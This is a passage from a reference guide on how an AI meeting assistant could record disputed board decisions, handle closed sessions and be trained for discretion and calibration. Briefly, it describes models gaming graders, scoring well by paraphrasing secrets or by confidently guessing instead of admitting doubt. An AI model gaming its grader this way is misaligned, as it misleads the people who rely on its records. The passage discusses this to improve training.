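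Those five blanks would be more informative than a fluent sentence about approval, but only if the model left them blank. Aghaebe and colleagues had a mild form of this problem, since some critics did not mention every aspect of a film. Meetings would be harder because a critic publishes one finished opinion, whereas a director in a meeting may argue for the higher figure, accept the lower one half an hour later, and add a condition on the way out.

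## How to record a decision that is unclear or disputed

The hospital's board members agree that someone said of the budget, "let's go with the lower figure, then, subject to finance", but they disagree about whether that remark decided anything. The answer depends on the board's rules and on what the other members meant by staying silent, so even a perfect transcript would not settle it.

### What makes something a decision

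A group's decision is usually valid only if the group has authority over the subject, a quorum (the minimum number of members required) is present, and the members either vote on a motion or reach consensus in a form the group accepts. The *Frequently Asked Questions* for Robert's Rules of Order, a manual that many US organisations follow, gives the manual's default rules. Laws and an organisation's own bylaws override the manual.

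Under these defaults, a majority means more than half of the votes cast, and abstentions do not count. The clinic vote of 5 to 2 would carry even if two more members had abstained. A board may presume that it still has a quorum until someone points out that it does not, but clear and convincing proof that the quorum was lost can later invalidate a decision. A note-taker that records who joins and leaves a call may have that proof in its log, so it should alert the chair as soon as attendance falls below the quorum.

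A board can also decide without a vote. If a proposal seems uncontroversial, the chair may ask whether there is "any objection" and, if there is none, declare it adopted. A single objection means the board must debate the proposal and vote on it. If the hospital's chair moved to the next item without asking for objections, the silence after the budget remark was not this kind of consent. Some boards are less formal, so an assistant needs to know a board's rules before it can tell whether a nod from the chair is enough to adopt a proposal.

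Emailing members one by one after a meeting cannot settle a decision that the meeting left unclear. Under Robert's Rules of Order, approval collected from members separately is invalid, even if they all agree, because they could not debate the proposal at a meeting. Their emails could still be useful evidence of what they thought they had decided at the time.

### Why silence is weak evidence of agreement

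Many international bodies decide by consensus, which usually means only that nobody objected. At the WTO, a body decides by consensus if no member present at the meeting formally objects. The UN's commission on international trade law collected legal opinions on the term and found that consensus does not imply unanimity, since countries often let a decision pass while stating reservations about it (UNCITRAL, 2007).

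Careless wording alone can cause a dispute. In 1973, the commission reported that it had unanimously adopted a decision on commercial arbitration. African countries then told another UN body that there had been no consensus on one paragraph, because their representatives had expressed reservations about it.

van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026), in *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, studied the problem in the Antarctic Treaty meetings, where any of the countries with decision-making rights can block a proposal. A country can support a proposal, veto it or stand aside, which means letting it pass without endorsing it. Using a mathematical model, they identified five routes to the same record of agreement. Applied to the hospital's budget, they would look like this:

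- A member supports the lower figure and says so.
- A member mildly favours it but sees too little benefit in speaking up.
- A member mildly opposes it, but blocking it is not worth the trouble.
- A member strongly opposes it but wants colleagues' goodwill on a later item.
- The person proposing it softens it until nobody objects. "Subject to finance" may have served this purpose.

The routes can combine, since each member may have a different reason. Van Elteren and Kleshnina also worked out how much can be learned from a set of records. If a body passed M decisions by consensus, of which D have a documented stand-aside and E have documented support from everyone who responded, then the share in which at least one member stood aside is between D/M and 1 − E/M. For example, if the hospital's board made 20 decisions without a vote, with D = 3 and E = 5, the share is between 15% and 75%. If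 the minutes document neither stand-asides nor support, it could be anything from 0% to 100%.

The Antarctic records also show why "approved" and "rejected" are too few labels. The researchers classified 366 proposals. The meetings immediately adopted 80% of those that revised existing arrangements but only 38% of those that created new ones. More than half of the proposals for new arrangements ended in an intermediate state, with 30% deferred or referred and 24% agreed to without a formal instrument. The meetings recorded only 7% as not agreed.

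A group can also fail to agree when almost all its members hold the same view. In 2022, all but one member of the Antarctic Treaty's environmental committee supported special protection for the emperor penguin, but the committee still could not recommend it. China still opposed protection for the species in 2025, when it co-proposed a revised plan for one penguin colony, which passed. A reader who saw only the adopted plan would not know that members still disagreed about protecting the species.

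The model's payoffs are assumptions, and the researchers found the patterns after looking at the records, so the study cannot show how often each motive occurs. Van Elteren and Kleshnina's practical suggestion, which does not depend on those numbers, is that records should also include stand-asides, maintained objections and the names of those who blocked a proposal.

### A format for the record

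An assistant can do something similar by giving every item a decision status.

| Status | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Voted | The members voted and the chair announced the result | Closing the clinic, 5 to 2 |
| Agreed without a vote | The chair asked for objections and heard none, or the board's rules accept some other sign of consent | Approving the last minutes |
| Tentative | Members leaned towards an option but did not take the step that would make it binding | The budget, before anyone complained |
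| Disputed | Members give different accounts of what they decided | The budget, once a member says that nothing was settled |
| Deferred | The board put the matter off | A parking policy, until next month |

These labels describe the outcome, not the mood. The clinic vote is "voted" although two members opposed it.

For any unclear or disputed item, the assistant should add the exact words it relied on and their timestamps, who spoke for and against, any conditions, and what would settle the matter. It should list silent members as having given no view. When UNCITRAL could not agree on parts of one draft treaty, it put them in square brackets and left them for a later conference.

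This is much more than minutes normally contain. Under Robert's Rules of Order, it is improper for minutes even to summarise discussion. But local law can require a summary, as it does for public bodies in Illinois, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Minutes; right to speak*.

The full format therefore belongs in a working draft that only the secretary sees at first. The secretary can then include the status and conditions in the minutes, naming a member only where the law requires it or the member wants a dissent on record. The secretary can also use the draft to check names, which the software often gets wrong.

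### The budget item written three ways

A false decision would read:

> The board approved the lower budget figure.

A useless hedge would read:

> The board had a wide-ranging discussion of the budget, and some members may have favoured a lower figure.

A good entry in the working draft would read:

> The budget decision is disputed. The board did not vote. At 2:47 one member said, "Let's go with the lower figure, then, subject to finance." Nobody replied, and the chair moved to the next item without asking for objections. Another member has since said that this settled nothing. The other five have not given a view. If the board did agree, its agreement depended on finance, but nobody said what finance had to confirm. A vote at the next meeting would settle the matter.

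The finance office would cut the budget if it read the entry that falsely records a decision. The hedged entry protects its writer from blame, because nobody could prove it wrong, but it doesn't help the office, which would have to telephone someone. From the good entry, the office would learn that nobody has clearly authorised a cut and that a vote could authorise one. Members can also check each sentence of the good entry against the recording or with a colleague.

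Readers can also see from the good entry, but not from the other two, that "subject to finance" is ambiguous. It might mean that the finance committee must approve the figure, or only that someone should check the arithmetic. The board could agree on the figure and still argue about what the phrase means.

The board can stay vague, and a "tentative" label would report that accurately, though a chair who was vague on purpose might dislike the result. But the board cannot expect the finance office to act on a decision it has avoided making.

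The entry is 80 words long, so a board would not want one like it for every item. For the clinic decision, "The board voted 5 to 2 to close the clinic" is enough.

### When the assistant should ask

The assistant could avoid much of this by asking the board what it meant. *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces OpenAI guidance that models should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking, and should usually attempt the task unless a mistake would be too serious. A simple formula can make that comparison explicit.

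Let p be the probability that the assistant's reading is right, L the cost of recording a false decision, and c the cost of a question. If the assistant records its reading without asking, the expected cost is (1 − p) × L. It should ask when

(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose recording a budget decision wrongly would do 40 times as much harm as a brief interruption, so L = 40 and c = 1. The assistant should then ask whenever p is below 0.975. If it is 60% sure that the board approved the lower figure, recording that without asking has an expected harm of 16, so it clearly should ask. If it is 99% sure of the clinic vote, the expected harm is 0.4, so it should not interrupt.

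Whether the assistant should ask depends on the stakes as well as the doubt. If a mistake about the colour of the new chairs had L = 5, the assistant would ask only when p fell below 0.8. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people reason in a similar way. They ask when their best available action could turn out much worse than what they would do if fully informed, so uncertainty matters most when mistakes have serious consequences.

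The formula leaves out the chance that someone will catch the mistake later. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called REVOIR that includes it. REVOIR generates several things the user might mean, simulates the answers to a possible question, and estimates how much those answers would improve the result. It makes the same estimate for acting first and receiving a correction, then picks the better option.

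In a household planning test with simulated users, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the users' preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. When users could easily correct mistakes, REVOIR often found no advantage in asking first.

Draft minutes allow that kind of correction. Suppose members reading the draft would catch a false budget decision 80% of the time, with a loss of 2 when they do. The expected loss from a false entry, L, falls from 40 to 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 40 = 9.6, and the assistant should ask only if p is below about 0.90. But this works only if nobody acts on the draft before it is corrected. If an agent creates a task to cut the budget as soon as the meeting ends, the correction may come too late, leaving L at 40.

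The weak point is p, because it comes from the model. In the California council study, the model tended to call a vote final where a human reader called it unclear, and an overconfident assistant will ask too few questions. More reasoning may not help, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as they reasoned more. A board could require the assistant to ask a question whenever certain signs appear, such as a spending figure without a vote or the words "subject to", however confident the model is.

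### Whom to ask, and when

The best time to clarify a decision is before the board moves to the next item, while everyone is still there and the members can turn a vague remark into a decision by voting on it. The assistant doesn't have to speak. It can show the secretary a short prompt, and the secretary can ask the chair, "Have we agreed the lower figure, and what does finance need to confirm?" That way, the chair doesn't face pressure from software in front of the board.

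Asking only the secretary after the meeting is easier and more discreet, but the secretary may not know what seven people meant. If a question at that stage has only a 50% chance of settling the matter, its expected benefit is halved, so with L = 40 and c = 1 the assistant should ask only if p is below 0.95. If nobody can answer, the assistant should mark the item tentative or disputed rather than record its best guess.

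Asking every member separately takes more effort, but it can reveal disagreements that nobody noticed. *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a manager who tells an engineer to "learn Torch", meaning an old version of the software. The engineer prepares to use the new version, though the two appear to agree in the transcript.

In this method, a model writes multiple-choice questions about the meeting, and each participant answers them alone. If two people choose different answers, they may have a hidden disagreement. In 18 real meetings with 43 participants, a small model trained for this task found an average of 2.89 disagreements per meeting that participants confirmed they had not voiced. Most of the meetings had only two participants, so a board meeting might have more hidden disagreements, or different kinds.

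Models struggled to identify disagreements from a transcript alone. They were tested on simulated conversations with planted disagreements and scored with F1, which falls when a model misses disagreements or raises false alarms. When models were simply asked to list the disagreements, the best scored 33.8%. The best general model, GPT-5.4, rose to 49.5% when it wrote questions for simulated participants to answer, and to 82% when it could also see the participants' private aims and assumptions. Newer models may do better, but a board's transcript still won't show what its members were privately thinking.

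At the hospital, one question might be, "Can finance now reduce the budget?", with the options "yes", "only after the finance committee approves" and "no, we have not decided". The answers would not be a vote, and they would be another record that an opponent might demand in discovery. Liu and colleagues advise showing the results to all participants, not only to the organiser, and treating a split as a reason to talk. Otherwise a secretary or chair could use the answers to identify who might resist, and then settle the matter privately.

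### Too many questions

People may start to ignore an assistant that asks constantly. The formula does not prevent this, because the assistant applies it to each question separately. With L = 40 and c = 1, an assistant that was 95% sure about each of 20 items would ask about all 20.

Hospitals have had this problem with automatic reminders. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined more than a million reminders, for example about vaccines, sent to 112 doctors and nurse practitioners. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one per patient visit, and 10% less likely with each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats.

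However, clinicians did not gradually stop responding to new reminders, so the number and repetition of reminders seem to have mattered more than familiarity. The study was observational, and accepting a medical reminder differs from answering a question about a budget. If the same 30% drop applied for each additional question after a meeting, a secretary who received four questions would be only about a third as likely to respond to each as one who received a single question (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34).

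Each extra question therefore does more harm when there are already many others. An assistant should rank its questions by (1 − p) × L, ask the top two or three, and mark the rest as doubts in the draft. It should not repeat a question that the secretary has already answered. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre where 92% of alerts were clinically insignificant. The centre introduced stricter criteria, which cut the number of alerts by 75%, and clinicians accepted more of those that remained.

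### When members dispute the draft

Suppose the secretary writes in the draft minutes that the board adopted the lower figure, and a member objects. Dummies explains that, under the usual procedure, the member must propose a correction rather than vote against the minutes, and that the board treats a disputed correction like any other amendment. This also helps the assistant, which can use a specific correction such as "replace 'adopted' with 'discussed'" to work out which evidence to find.

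Until the board settles the dispute, the draft should show both accounts side by side. The assistant should not quietly replace one with the other because the chair, or whoever wrote last, asked it to. It can quote what was said, give the time in the recording, and note whether the chair called for objections. It should offer the audio as well as the transcript, since the software may have misheard a word. It should not say who is right, because whether silence counted as consent depends on the board's rules.

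The board then decides on the correction. Robert's Rules of Order distinguishes two cases:

- Before approval, the secretary corrects the text itself. The next minutes report only that the board approved the earlier ones "as corrected".
- After approval, a member must move to amend something previously adopted, and the minutes give the exact wording of that motion. If it passes, the secretary leaves the original text alone and may add a note in the margin.

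The marginal note is a good model for software. An assistant that answers questions about old meetings should give the corrected version and mention the earlier one. If it relies on a stored summary from the day of the meeting, it may keep repeating the version the board rejected.

A majority could misuse this procedure. Five members who now regret the lower figure might "correct" the minutes to say that they never adopted it. Civility, a training firm, points out that refusing to approve the minutes does not undo a decision, because changing a decision requires a separate procedure. The hospital could often avoid the argument by voting again on the budget. But if finance had already cancelled a contract based on the first draft, the hospital would still have to settle what happened at the original meeting.

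The member who loses the vote on the correction may still want an objection on record. According to UNCITRAL, UN reports generally give a dissent in the dissenter's own words. A board could do the same, and the assistant should copy the statement word for word.

### Whether to keep the recording

Many lawyers want the recording of a meeting deleted, even though it could resolve a dispute about what was decided. Holland & Knight (2026), a US law firm, notes that each record an AI assistant makes of a meeting might contradict other evidence. White & Case's *When every word is recorded* warns that if a transcript differs from the minutes, an opponent or regulator may rely on whichever is more detailed.

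The simplest answer is to delete the recording when the minutes are approved. Clifford Chance recommends this, with short retention periods and automatic deletion as the default, subject to any duty to preserve evidence. It gives members one chance to check the draft against the recording. But if the software deletes recordings after 30 days and the board meets every three months, the recording will be gone before anyone votes on the minutes. The deletion date should therefore depend on approval rather than a fixed time limit. Even then, a member who notices a mistake a month after approval will have no recording to check.

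Sealed storage for a fixed time would help that member. Illinois requires public bodies to record every closed meeting in audio or video. A body may destroy a recording only after 18 months, and only once it has approved both the destruction and the written minutes. Elected members may listen at the body's main office or storage site with an official present, and nobody may take the recording away without a vote or a court order. Iowa also requires public bodies to record their closed sessions and, according to FindLaw's text of the law, to keep the sealed recordings for at least one year.

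In Illinois, the seal works because the law protects the recording from discovery unless the public body consents or lifts confidentiality. The exception is a case brought to enforce the open meetings law, in which a judge can examine the recording privately. If a private hospital marks a file "sealed", an opponent in a lawsuit can still demand it, so keeping a recording for 18 months mostly adds risk for the hospital.

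A compromise is to keep only the recordings of disputed items. When a member proposes a correction, the assistant would keep the recording of that item until the board rules on the correction, and delete the rest when the board approves the minutes. The hospital would then hold perhaps 20 minutes about the budget instead of a whole afternoon. The assistant should keep the entire discussion of the item, because a short clip of "let's go with the lower figure" could mislead if someone had said ten minutes earlier that the vote would be next month.

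If a group keeps recordings only of disputed items, someone who plans to sue could dispute an item just to preserve its recording, and an opponent would know that whatever survived was controversial. Requiring objectors to propose a specific correction would discourage the vaguest complaints. Keeping only these recordings also would not help with disputes that arise after the minutes are approved, but sending members the draft within a few days, while they remember the meeting, should make those disputes rarer.

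Keeping disputed passages seems the best of the three options for a private board's ordinary business. Sealed storage suits public bodies when the law protects it, especially where citizens need a way to check that a closed session was lawful.

### If the disputed item was in camera

Two directors might later disagree about whether the chief executive's raise starts in January or April. If the hospital turned the note-taker off for the pay discussion, they will have no recording to check, so the decision is worth confirming before the chief executive returns. In half a minute, the chair can read out the amount, the start date and any conditions, and someone can write them down by hand.

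Robert's Rules of Order allows votes in executive session, so the board can clarify the decision's status by voting before the session ends. Closed sessions sometimes need a fuller record than open ones. In North Carolina, for example, a local government board must record more than its actions in a closed session, according to the UNC School of Government.

A public body in Illinois would have to record its pay discussion. An ordinary audio recorder satisfies this requirement and, unlike an AI note-taker, cannot email anyone a summary. If the two directors disagreed, they could listen to the recording together under supervision.

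The assistant should also keep the dispute itself confidential. If an open list of unresolved items included "Executive pay: disputed", the chief executive would learn that the board was divided. The assistant should keep that entry in the closed record and send any question about it only to someone who attended the session. If the secretary reports to the chief executive and also had to leave, the chair should name a director to answer. Payroll should receive nothing until the board has met again in closed session and settled the date.

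## How the behaviour could be specified and trained

A hospital that buys a meeting assistant gets the vendor's default settings and whatever general principles the model's developer trained into it. These probably don't specify what the assistant should do when the lawyer speaks unexpectedly, or when two directors remember the budget item differently. The five rules below are this reference's own proposal for such situations. No company or professional body has adopted them, and a board would have to adapt them to its bylaws and local law. A hard case follows each rule, because easy cases would not show whether the rule works.

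### Five draft rules

> When a closed item begins, stop recording. If the board wants a record of the item, write only its decisions, in a separate file that only entitled people can open.

During the clinic debate, a director asks whether the closure could affect the lawsuit, and the lawyer talks for ten seconds before the assistant recognises legal advice. The assistant should stop recording, keep those ten seconds out of every summary, and tell the secretary that it recorded them. It should not erase them on its own initiative, because the hospital may have a duty to preserve them for the lawsuit.

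> A meeting assistant should send each part of the record only to people entitled to that part. Being invited to the meeting or hosting the call does not entitle anyone to the record.

A director who missed the meeting would normally be entitled to see the pay decision, but this one is also the chief executive's business partner. The calendar does not show that relationship, and the assistant should not investigate directors' private lives. It should use the list of recipients that the chair approved for the closed item. If there is no list, it should hold the record back and ask.

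> State in every summary that it covers open business only, whether or not the board held a closed session.

The sentence achieves little if the summary numbers its items 1, 2 and 5, because the gap shows that items were removed. The assistant should renumber them and keep timestamps only in the secretary's working draft. If the chief executive has already seen "executive pay (closed)" on the agenda, the session's existence is not secret, and the summary can mention it as ordinary minutes would.

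> Record a decision only with a quotation of the words that made it. Otherwise, label the item tentative, disputed or deferred.

Suppose the members had voted on the clinic by raising their hands, and the chair had said only "That's carried." The assistant should write that the motion carried and ask the secretary for the count, rather than infer it from who had argued for what.

> The assistant should follow the board's rules and votes first. Within those limits, the chair decides when an item is closed and who receives its record, and the secretary decides the wording of the draft. Any member may propose a correction or have their dissent recorded. The host has no authority over the content or the recipients, and nobody may order a false entry.

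The chair might tell the assistant to write that the board approved the lower budget figure, while the secretary wants the item marked as disputed. The secretary's wording should stand in the draft, even though the chair is more senior, and the assistant should show the chair's version as a proposed correction until the board votes. This gives the secretary a lot of power, so if the secretary reports to the chief executive, the board should choose a director to decide the wording of any item about the chief executive.

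### "What did they say about me?"

The chief executive may put this question to the assistant the next morning. If a director praised the chief executive's report during the open clinic debate, the assistant can say so. It should add something like, "I can answer only from the open part of the meeting. For anything else, please ask the chair." It should give the same reply after a meeting with no closed session, so that the reply doesn't reveal whether one took place. It should not claim that nobody said anything else.

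A reply like this may invite more questions. In *Say Something Else*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that write messages for people with something to hide. Their principle is that a message should disclose only what its purpose requires. An employee who wants time off for a job interview has to give the supervisor a date, but not the reason.

Xiao and colleagues used seven models to compare three ways an assistant could protect a secret in 792 situations: leaving it out, describing it vaguely, or replacing it with a plausible invention. Another model then played the recipient and asked two natural follow-up questions, and a further model tried to guess the secret. The follow-up questions raised the share of exact guesses by 11.8 percentage points when the assistant had been vague, 8.3 when it had left the secret out, and 3.9 when it had invented something. Xiao and colleagues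 favour invention overall, largely because it met the recipients' needs better.

A meeting assistant cannot invent a cover story. Telling the chief executive that "the board only talked about parking" would be a lie, and it would falsify the minutes if anyone copied it into them. The results also give less reason to lie than the recommendation suggests, because omission leaked least with every model. On a scale where an exact guess counts as 1 and a guess of the right general category as 0.5, leakage after the follow-up questions averaged 0.16 for omission, 0.22 for invention, 0.24 for vagueness and 0.29 for no protection. The assistant should therefore leave the subject out completely, since even a phrase like "a sensitive personnel matter" gives the chief executive a clue.

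### When the chair wants a dissent removed

Suppose two board members voted against closing a clinic, and the chair asks the assistant to remove their dissent from the draft minutes. The assistant's response should depend on what the chair wants removed. Minutes usually leave out names, so the chair can reasonably ask to omit the dissenters' names. "The board voted to close the clinic" is also true without the vote count, and the secretary can accept that wording if the board's rules don't require a count.

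If a board member asked for their dissent to be recorded, the chair cannot withdraw that request for them. The assistant should leave the dissent in, explain why, and refer the chair to the secretary. If the chair wants the draft to say that the board voted "unanimously", the assistant should refuse, no matter who else agrees.

### What belongs in software

In a meeting product, ordinary software should control access rights, recording and deletion, rather than instructions to the model, because these functions have to work every time and require little judgement. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also distinguishes the model, which the specification describes, from the entire product, which includes features such as memory and monitoring.

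When the chief executive asks a question, the software should check who is asking and give the model only the files that person may read. The recording switch should cut off the audio before it reaches speech recognition, instead of telling the model to ignore it. Deletion software should find every copy, check whether the hospital must preserve any of them, and report what it removed.

Software fails too, as the exposed records at tl;dv showed. But engineers can usually reproduce and repair a software fault, whereas a model may respond differently to the same request each time. Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) quotes a study in which GPT-5's privacy violation rate was 9.6% over 40 tasks and rose to 25.1% when each prompt ran five times, because different attempts leaked different details.

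The model is still needed for judgements that depend on the meaning of what people say. An access list cannot detect that the lawyer has started giving advice, that "add $40,000 to the executive salary line" reveals a raise, or whether "let's go with the lower figure" was a decision.

### Turning promises into checks

A hospital may have a good confidentiality policy that none of its software can read. Park, Sayom and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, describe a way to connect written privacy commitments to automatic checks. Each statement in a policy becomes a record of where it came from, what it covers and what kind of statement it is. For example, "the note-taker is off during closed items" describes a mechanism, while "nobody outside the session can learn what was said" promises an outcome. The system links these records to a particular version of a product or dataset and compares them with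 what a test finds. There are four possible results:

- The finding is consistent with a commitment.
- It contradicts a commitment.
- No commitment covers it.
- The evidence is too weak or conflicting to tell.

In one test, the researchers used the approved protocol of a study with wearable sensors, which barred data such as raw recordings and direct identifiers from publication. The checker caught all eight violations they planted and raised no false alarms in nine checks of a clean version. The test was small and its rules were explicit, but rules for a meeting assistant can be just as explicit, such as "the chief executive is not on the recipient list for closed items".

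A second test shows why the wording of a promise matters. Two public releases of hospital records used separately generated patient identifiers. For records whose contents recurred in both releases, Park and colleagues searched 443,852 hospital admissions for each one's counterpart and found it more than 97% of the time. These matches broke no documented promise, because the documentation covered only the identifiers.

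The same thing could happen to the hospital's board. If the board's policy is only to turn the note-taker off, the board could follow it and the chief executive could still work out the raise from a list of tasks. The board should also promise an outcome, for example that nothing sent to the chief executive will reveal the pay decision before the chair does.

PACT does not enforce rules or decide whether an organisation has obeyed the law, and its creators tested it on research data, not meetings. AI coding agents helped write the records under human supervision. Fully automatic extraction from documents did not meet the standard Park and colleagues set for replacing the reviewed records, so someone at the hospital would have to check that the records match the policy. When a policy does not cover something, such as how long to keep data, the checker flags the gap for review instead of assuming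 a default. This would help a board that has never discussed when to delete transcripts.

### From a written rule to a trained model

OpenAI calls its specification "an interface, not an implementation", meaning it leaves the training methods open. It is written mainly for people, including the staff who train and evaluate models against it. OpenAI usually aims to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of what its models do.

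The specification includes short examples near the boundary of a rule, usually with one response that complies and one that does not. Boards could write similar examples. In one, the chair asks "Any objections?" after the budget remark, hears none and declares the figure adopted. In another, the chair moves on without asking. The statement "The board agreed to the lower figure" is correct only in the first example.

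OpenAI also warns that a model can produce the right output in training for unintended reasons and then fail in new situations. If every closed item in the training examples concerned pay, a model might learn to withhold discussions of pay rather than closed discussions. It would then omit an open discussion of nurses' wages and reveal a merger discussed in closed session. The examples should therefore include open discussions of pay and closed discussions of routine subjects like parking.

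### Building simulated meetings

Real closed sessions make poor training material because they are confidential and often nobody can say for certain what an ambiguous remark meant. In a simulated meeting, the designer first decides what is true and then has a model write the conversation.

In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) built workplace and personal scenarios this way, though none about meetings. Models invented a person and a task, listed the facts the task needed and the facts to protect, and hid both among realistic emails and calendar entries. The researchers kept only the scenarios in which an ordinary agent leaked something. They also removed near-duplicates and limited each domain to a quarter of the collection, partly because the models kept producing medical scenarios.

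For board meetings, the procedure could be:

1. Decide who is present for each item, who may know each fact, and the true status of every decision.
2. Have a model write the transcript, including interruptions, jokes and changes of subject.
3. Ask experienced secretaries to label a sample without seeing the intended answers, and discard the meetings on which they disagree with the design.
4. Make a near-copy of each meeting with one important detail changed.
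5. Add readers who ask questions afterwards, some of them persistently.

Near-copies of a meeting make it harder for a model to succeed by guessing from the general subject. The designer could, for example, remove the chair's request for objections or the words "subject to finance" from a copy. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method with factual questions. Each question originally came with two relevant paragraphs among several distracting ones, and the researchers removed one, both or neither of the relevant paragraphs.

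The persistent readers should include someone whose interests conflict with the board's. General norms about who may know what do not prepare a model for an opponent who probes for information to use against the person the model serves. *Loyal Agents* (2026) trains agents against such an opponent.

People will not always agree on the labels. In Tamber and colleagues' study, pairs of annotators agreed 78.4% of the time about whether a response leaked. A board that wants its own norms followed should have its secretary label some of the examples.

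### Dividing the work

A vendor can use the simulated meetings to improve a product without retraining any model. One option is to split the work of summarising among several model calls, as *1-2-3 Check* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does. The first call extracts the events from the transcript, the next marks each one as private or public, and the last writes the summary.

In ConfAIde's meeting test, the summary also goes to the person the secret is about, and it should still cover the public business. The table shows how often summaries in this test leaked the secret, how often they left out public information, and how often they did at least one of the two.

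| Set-up | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 23% leaked, 12% omitted, 26.3% either | 29.5% leaked, 23.5% omitted, 48.5% either |
| One call, with step-by-step reasoning | 2% leaked, 32.5% omitted, 34% either | 3% leaked, 27.5% omitted, 29.5% either |
| Best arrangement of three calls | 8.5% leaked, 10% omitted, 17.5% either | 3% leaked, 19.5% omitted, 20.5% either |

Reasoning alone almost stopped the leaks, but about three in ten summaries left out something that everyone was entitled to know. Dividing the work gave a better balance between leaks and omissions. GPT-4o did best when the writer got the marked events without the transcript, while Llama did best when the writer got the transcript and only the public events.

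Picking the best of several arrangements after seeing the results also overstates how well the method works. The other three-call arrangements for GPT-4o had error rates of 23% to 24.5%, hardly better than a single call given the margins of error. Both models are now old. A board has one advantage over this test, because the secretary can mark the closed items in advance, which removes much of the checker's guesswork.

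### Rewarding discretion

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to privacy using a synthetic dataset, which *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) puts at about 700 examples. Their reward was simple:

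reward = share of needed facts included − share of forbidden facts included

If a summary contains three of the four facts that finance needs and one of the two secrets, it scores 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. An empty summary and one that includes everything both score 0.

Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* gives the results for four small models on PrivacyLens, a set of tests in which agents act on someone's behalf. Helpfulness is scored from 0 to 3.

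| Model | Before | Told to reason about privacy | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.9% leaked, 1.78 helpful | 28.8% leaked, 1.17 helpful | 31.1% leaked, 1.84 helpful |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.3% leaked, 1.99 helpful | 44.8% leaked, 2.13 helpful | 33.7% leaked, 2.08 helpful |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% leaked, 1.05 helpful | 21.3% leaked, 1.29 helpful | 18.5% leaked, 1.18 helpful |
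| Qwen2.5 14B | 52.9% leaked, 2.37 helpful | 42.8% leaked, 2.27 helpful | 33.9% leaked, 2.30 helpful |

Training cut leaks by about a third in three of the models and reduced their helpfulness little or not at all. It had no effect on Llama, which leaked less to begin with but was also the least helpful. In the other models, a third of responses still leaked after training, so a board could not rely on this training alone.

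The grader in this method looks for particular words, so a model can score well by paraphrasing a secret. *Indistinguishable Agents* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2026) offers a better test, which builds two simulated worlds that differ only in the secret and checks whether an observer can use the agent's behaviour to distinguish them. In the paper's main example, an agent shops for someone whose pension fund has collapsed. The agent never mentions the pension, but it tells the store's assistant that the customer is retired and has financial difficulties.

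Their reward can be written as

reward = task success − λ × ℓ

Here ℓ measures how strongly the observer's evidence points to the true secret. It is the logarithm of how many times more likely that evidence is in the true world than in the other one. If the evidence fits both worlds equally well, ℓ is 0 and there is no penalty. Negative values also count as 0, and a cap stops a single bad attempt from dominating. The number λ sets how much privacy matters compared with the task.

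Before training, an observer model identified the right world about 90% of the time on the harder shopping tasks. After training, it was right about 52% of the time, which is close to chance. When training penalised only explicit mentions, the observer was still right about 75% of the time. Task success rose from 58.6% to 83.8%, but mostly through practice, since training on the task alone raised it to 87.7%. The trained agent protected its users without inventing stories, which matters for an assistant that writes minutes.

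Results were weaker when the agent wrote a message, the task closest to a meeting summary. The observer's accuracy fell from about 80% to 60%. He and colleagues ran each training method only once. Their simulated store used a scripted question, so a persistent chief executive would be a harder test.

For the hospital, two simulated board meetings could be identical except that the board raises the chief executive's pay by $40,000 in one and leaves it unchanged in the other. The summary for the chief executive should be the same in both, including its tasks and budget totals. The instructions to payroll should differ, because payroll has to pay the new salary. Each pair of meetings therefore needs a separate target for each reader.

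### Why guessing pays

Besides keeping deliberations secret, the assistant has to learn to recognise when the board decided nothing. Suppose a grader gives one point for the correct decision and zero for anything else, including "unclear". If a model assigns a 10% chance to the board having approved the lower figure, it scores 0.1 points on average for writing "approved" and none for writing "unclear", so it does better by always guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that this kind of grading helps to explain why models state falsehoods confidently. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

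The 2025 paper proposes telling the model how confident it must be before it answers. If the threshold is t, a correct answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. If the model is 60% sure, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3, so it should abstain. If it is 95% sure, the expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so it should answer. If a budget decision justifies asking whenever the assistant is less than 97.5% sure, the matching penalty is 39 points.

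A squared-error score, also called a Brier score, rewards honest probabilities directly. Let p be the chance that an answer is right and q the confidence that the model states. The loss is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so the expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term does not depend on the model's output, and the first is zero only when q equals p. If the model's confidence is 60%, its expected loss is 0.24 when it outputs 60% and 0.40 when it outputs 100%. Understating confidence also raises the expected loss, to 0.33 for an output of 30%.

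Used alone, this score would let a model give a deliberately wrong answer, state 0% confidence and lose nothing. Damani and colleagues fixed this by adding a point for a correct answer. The honest model that is 60% sure then averages 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 points, the overconfident one averages 0.20, and the deliberately wrong one gets 0.

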